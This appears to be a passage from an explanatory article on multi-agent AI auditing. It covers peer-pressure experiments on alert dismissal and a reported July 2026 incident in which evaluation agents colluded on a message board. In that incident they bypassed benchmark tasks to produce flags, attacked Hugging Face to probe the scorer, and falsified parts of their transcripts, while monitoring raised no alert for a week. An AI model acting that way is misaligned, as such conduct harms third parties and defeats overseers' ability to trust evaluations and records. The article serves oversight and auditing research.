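| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

These forecasts used a slightly simpler formula that counts each agent among its own possible partners. Correcting for this changes the forecasts by at most about one percentage point.

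Magistrali and Shani set themselves an easy test. It allowed an error of 0.05, so a constant guess of 0.65 would also have passed, though with an average error of 0.029 instead of 0.006. It is more impressive that their forecasts from attack-free logs were more accurate than estimates interpolated from actual attacks with one, three and six adversaries, which had average errors of 0.016 to 0.021. However, the researchers had already seen the results of those attacks when they chose the type of model.

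The close match was partly luck. With two adversaries, agents dismissed more often at a given count than they had in the logs, which alone would have made the forecast 2.8 percentage points too low. The memories also did not follow the binomial distribution, which offset 2.1 points of that error.

Magistrali and Shani then used the same curve, measured in groups of 12, to forecast larger groups:

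| Agents | Adversaries | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.537 | 0.527 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.710 | 0.681 |
| 48 | 0 | 0.537 | 0.530 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.707 | 0.674 |

The average depends on the share of adversaries and hardly at all on the size of the group, as a mean-field model requires. All ten forecasts in this set, five of which are in the table, were within 0.05 of the measured values, but all were too high, by about 0.03 for groups under attack. Most of the measured values fell below the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges, so the method has a systematic error as well as random ones.

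Random variation also shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as the theory predicts, although it was larger than forecast. In groups without adversaries, the average dismissal probability varied from round to round with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points for 12 agents and 3.2 for 48, so four times as many agents halved the variation.

An accurate forecast of the average is not enough to predict whether a group will cross a critical threshold. Magistrali and Shani call a group *captured* if at least 75 per cent of its honest agents dismiss the alert in three consecutive rounds. With six adversaries among 12 agents, all eight groups were captured within 60 rounds, but so was one of eight groups with no adversaries. With 16 adversaries among 48 agents, the median capture time was 6 rounds, below the forecast range of 11 to 58.

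### Recovery after an attack

According to the fitted model, the main alert has only one stable dismissal rate for each number of adversaries. The slope of F is at most five times the largest difference between neighbouring values of g(d), which gives 0.904. This is below 1, so each application of F brings any two starting rates closer together, and a group can't stay at a high rate after the adversaries leave. The same calculation gives 4 for the example with two stable levels. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.904 figure runs from 0.78 to 1.02, so the evidence that it is below 1 is not conclusive.

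The experiments fit this picture on average. In one test, six adversaries attacked for either 5 or 30 rounds before fresh honest agents replaced them. At the end of the recovery period, the average dismissal rates were 0.529 and 0.531, close to the rates before the attack. However, only five of the eight groups in each condition ended within five points of their own starting rate.

How the adversaries are removed may also matter. When the researchers removed them from four captured groups without replacing them, every group left the captured state but returned to it 48 to 56 rounds after the removal. Only six agents remained in each group, and small groups fluctuate more, which may explain why they returned.

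### Alike alone, different together

The two backup alerts differ only in whether a minor record is missing or has arrived late. A single agent dismisses the first with probability 39 per cent and the second with 34 per cent. In groups of 12 without adversaries, the rates are about 26 and 54 per cent. Interaction widens the gap from 4 points to 28 and reverses its direction.

Whether single agents judge the two alerts alike depends on which option the prompt lists first. With escalation first, as in all the group experiments, the figures are 40 and 32 per cent. With dismissal first, both are 37 per cent. Neither pair of figures predicts the rates in the groups.

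Magistrali and Shani also tried to predict the group's behaviour from one agent by giving it invented histories of encounters. For the main alert, this method overestimated the group's dismissal rate by 18 percentage points. It worked well for a different alert, where the prompt stated a rule against dismissing when a required record is missing. The model broke this rule less than 0.2 per cent of the time alone and about 1.1 per cent of the time in groups, with or without six silent adversaries. This case was easy to predict because the silent adversaries changed almost nothing. When the adversaries gave reasons, the rate rose to 4.9 per cent.

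Showing honest agents one another's reasons had mixed results on the main alert. With reasons shared, six adversaries raised the dismissal rate by 2.8 points, compared with 14 points when reasons were hidden. But sharing reasons also raised the dismissal rate without an attack from 56 to 62 per cent, and all six attacked groups were captured in both conditions. An auditor who measured only the adversaries' effect would have counted the change as a clear improvement.

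All these group results come from one small model. Magistrali and Shani screened models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but most of them dismissed each alert either almost always or almost never, which left no curve to measure. That doesn't show that those models resist peer pressure. The prompt also rewards agents for matching, so the experiment can't show whether they would follow one another without that reward. The main alert has no correct answer, so a higher dismissal rate indicates influence but not necessarily error.

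### The July 2026 incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started an evaluation that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. An agent proves it has completed a task by retrieving a piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened instead.

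About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Graber counts 684 attackers among the 1,206 agents in METR's published data, although the data file's summary gives 688.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark. Graber reports that, by OpenAI's account, 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there came from a set of 198 that no model had ever solved. Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer.

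The agents were right that the published benchmark makes that check, but OpenAI's scorer for the version they were in did not. OpenAI concludes that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

Graber used METR's data to work out what share of the agents on the board were attacking each hour. The share stayed at about 22 per cent for 32 hours, then rose to 92 per cent in about 13 hours on 11 July. Of the six discoveries that made attacking more effective, the agents made two during the steady period and four on 11 July.

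Influence on the board was very uneven. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. The investigators identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators, and Graber notes that all eleven had stopped by early on 12 July, when activity wound down.

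This evidence is unusually detailed but incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report says so. The investigators never received some of the communication, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

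### A threshold for joining the attack

Graber models an agent that already has a flag from the message board and must decide whether to attack. Let π be the agent's estimate of the probability that the scorer checks where the flag came from. If the agent doesn't attack, it expects to pass with probability 1 − π. An attack might let it alter the record of how it got the flag and pass even a strict check, but the agent might also be caught and fail.

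Attacking is worthwhile when

π × (ψ + c) > (1 − π) × η

Here ψ is the rate at which an attacker succeeds in altering its own record, and η is the rate at which it expects to get caught. The value the agent places on helping the group find a method that works for everyone is c, which grows with the number of agents on the board. The left side is the benefit if the scorer is strict, and the right side is what the agent stands to lose if the scorer is lenient, since it would then be risking a pass it already had.

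Solving for π gives the threshold

π** = η / (η + ψ + c)

with c taken at the board's busiest moment. Graber proves that if the shared belief is at or below this threshold, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody attacks. Above it, at least one agent attacks, under a mild condition on when the agents are present. The threshold doesn't determine how many others follow.

Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance per hour of altering its own record, puts a value equivalent to another 2 per cent on helping the group, and sees a 3 per cent chance per hour of getting caught. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 1 + 2), or 50 per cent. The table shows how it changes:

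| Situation | Alter own record (ψ) | Help the group (c) | Get caught (η) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Detection three times as likely | 1 | 2 | 9 | 75% |
| Records ten times as hard to alter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 91% |
| Records impossible to alter | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

Agents that are 80 per cent sure of a check would attack in the first two situations but not in the last two.

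The formula implies that a more convincing check, which raises π, gives agents more reason to tamper with the evidence. Telling them that nobody will check would remove this motive but make the evaluation useless. Graber therefore recommends keeping records where agents can't alter them. As long as the agents aren't completely certain that the scorer checks, an attack then carries a risk and has no benefit.

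Graber concedes that this result is close to true by definition, because altering the record is the only thing an attack can achieve in the model. Real agents may have other reasons to attack. They also have to know that the record can't be altered, and the agents in July were already mistaken about the scorer. Unalterable records still have an advantage that doesn't depend on the model, because investigators could trust them when tracing an incident, unlike the falsified transcripts.

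### What identical agents could not reproduce

To test the game, Graber gave it the recorded times at which agents reached the board and ended their runs. All the agents had the same belief π. Graber then adjusted five numbers, including π, ψ and η, to match the timing of the attack. The table compares the record with this model and with a later version in which beliefs differ and the six discovery times are given:

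| Feature | Record | Identical beliefs | Differing beliefs, discoveries given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Steady minority before the rise | 22% | none | 21% |
| When half of those present were attacking, 11 July | about 09:30 | about 09:30 | about 11:30 |
| Share attacking late on 11 July | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
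| Attackers' median remaining time on arrival, relative to other agents' | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

The identical-belief model got the total and the timing about right but missed the other features. None of the 3,454 parameter settings for which the calculation converged produced the long steady minority. When agents share a belief and see the same board, a change that makes attacking worthwhile for one tends to make it worthwhile for many others at once. That also explains why the model had three times too many agents joining in the busiest hour. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable parameters matched total participation better than the game did with five.

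Adding the discovery times helped because each discovery made it easier to alter a record and so lowered the threshold. In the version in the last column, the expected rate of getting caught is 0.001 per hour, and the rate of altering a record starts at 0.0001 per hour and doubles with each discovery. The threshold therefore starts at 91 per cent and falls to 83, 71, 56, 38, 24 and then 14 per cent.

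This falling threshold produces the recorded pattern because the agents' beliefs differ. Agents attack from the beginning if they are more than 91 per cent sure of a check, which explains the steady minority. After each discovery, the agents whose beliefs lie between the old threshold and the new one join them, so the rise takes hours rather than happening all at once. Agents that are less than 14 per cent sure never join. The typical error in the predicted share of agents that had attacked so far fell from 5.4 percentage points to about 2, compared with 4.3 for the S-shaped curve.

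The improved fit is weaker evidence for the game than it may seem. In this version, the agents only compare their own beliefs with a threshold that public events move, and they don't affect one another. The timing of the rise is also partly built in, because four of the six discovery times fall on 11 July. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs, so Graber had to infer their distribution from the same participation data that the distribution is meant to explain.

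### Why the model cannot make the discoveries

Graber also tried generating the discoveries within the model, at a rate proportional to the number of agents attacking. This failed for two reasons. If nobody is attacking, nobody makes a discovery, so a discovery can't start the attack. And agents that expect others to make a discovery soon do better to wait than to take the risk themselves. When Graber modeled the discoveries as a gradual build-up of knowledge, the build-up typically reached its halfway point 20 hours after the surge in participation it was supposed to cause.

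In the real incident, a few agents made the discoveries, and at least one did so on another agent's instructions. Graber distinguishes about a dozen agents that experimented and gave directions, about a hundred that reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 that used them. A mean-field model can represent the roughly 700 users, which responded to the same public information, but it averages away the dozen experimenters, whose individual actions changed what everyone else could do. A model with major players could represent the experimenters separately, but Graber leaves that to future work.

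Even among the 700, some agents may have joined because a coordinator asked them to. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 25 were acting on a direct assignment (an agent could have both motives). Graber suggests comparing agents that arrived at the same time with the same time left, to see whether those with assignments attacked earlier or more often. The published data don't show which agents received assignments, so outsiders can't yet run this comparison.

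Graber's paper is a single-author preprint dated 2 October 2026, written with substantial help from language models. It describes the model's failed versions in detail, and its code is public. But Graber built and refined the model after seeing the incident it describes, and the paper does not test it on any other incident.

### Auditing one agent and auditing the population

In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, tests of one agent were informative when a written rule decided the alert and the adversaries stayed silent. They failed on borderline alerts, where the agent had no strong preference that its peers would have to overcome. An auditor could therefore test single agents first, which takes fewer resources, and save group tests for the questions on which those agents waver.

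Testing a single agent could not have revealed the message board, because an agent running alone has nobody to write to. Reading each agent's reasoning during the real run would have been more useful. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. But OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, a week after activity on the board had wound down.

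Group tests have a different weakness. Magistrali and Shani's forecast assumes that agents will keep responding the same way to a given number of dismissals. In July, each discovery changed what an attack could achieve, which changed how agents responded to the board. An auditor who had studied only the 32 steady hours would have expected about 22 per cent of the agents to be attacking the next day, but 92 per cent were. Group tests therefore need to include sudden public news, such as a message that a forbidden shortcut now works.

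They also need to measure how much agents differ. Suppose the threshold for attacking is 91 per cent. If every agent is 50 per cent sure of a check, none attacks. If half are 5 per cent sure and half are 95 per cent sure, the average is still 50 per cent, but half of them attack.

Coordinators are hard to find by sampling agents. Eleven of the 1,206 agents were coordinators, so a random sample of 30 has a 76 per cent chance of including none. Their influence is easier to detect, since nine of the 30 agents in METR's sample had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. An auditor can therefore find an influential agent outside the sample by tracing assignments back to their source, provided the agents have not been able to alter the records.
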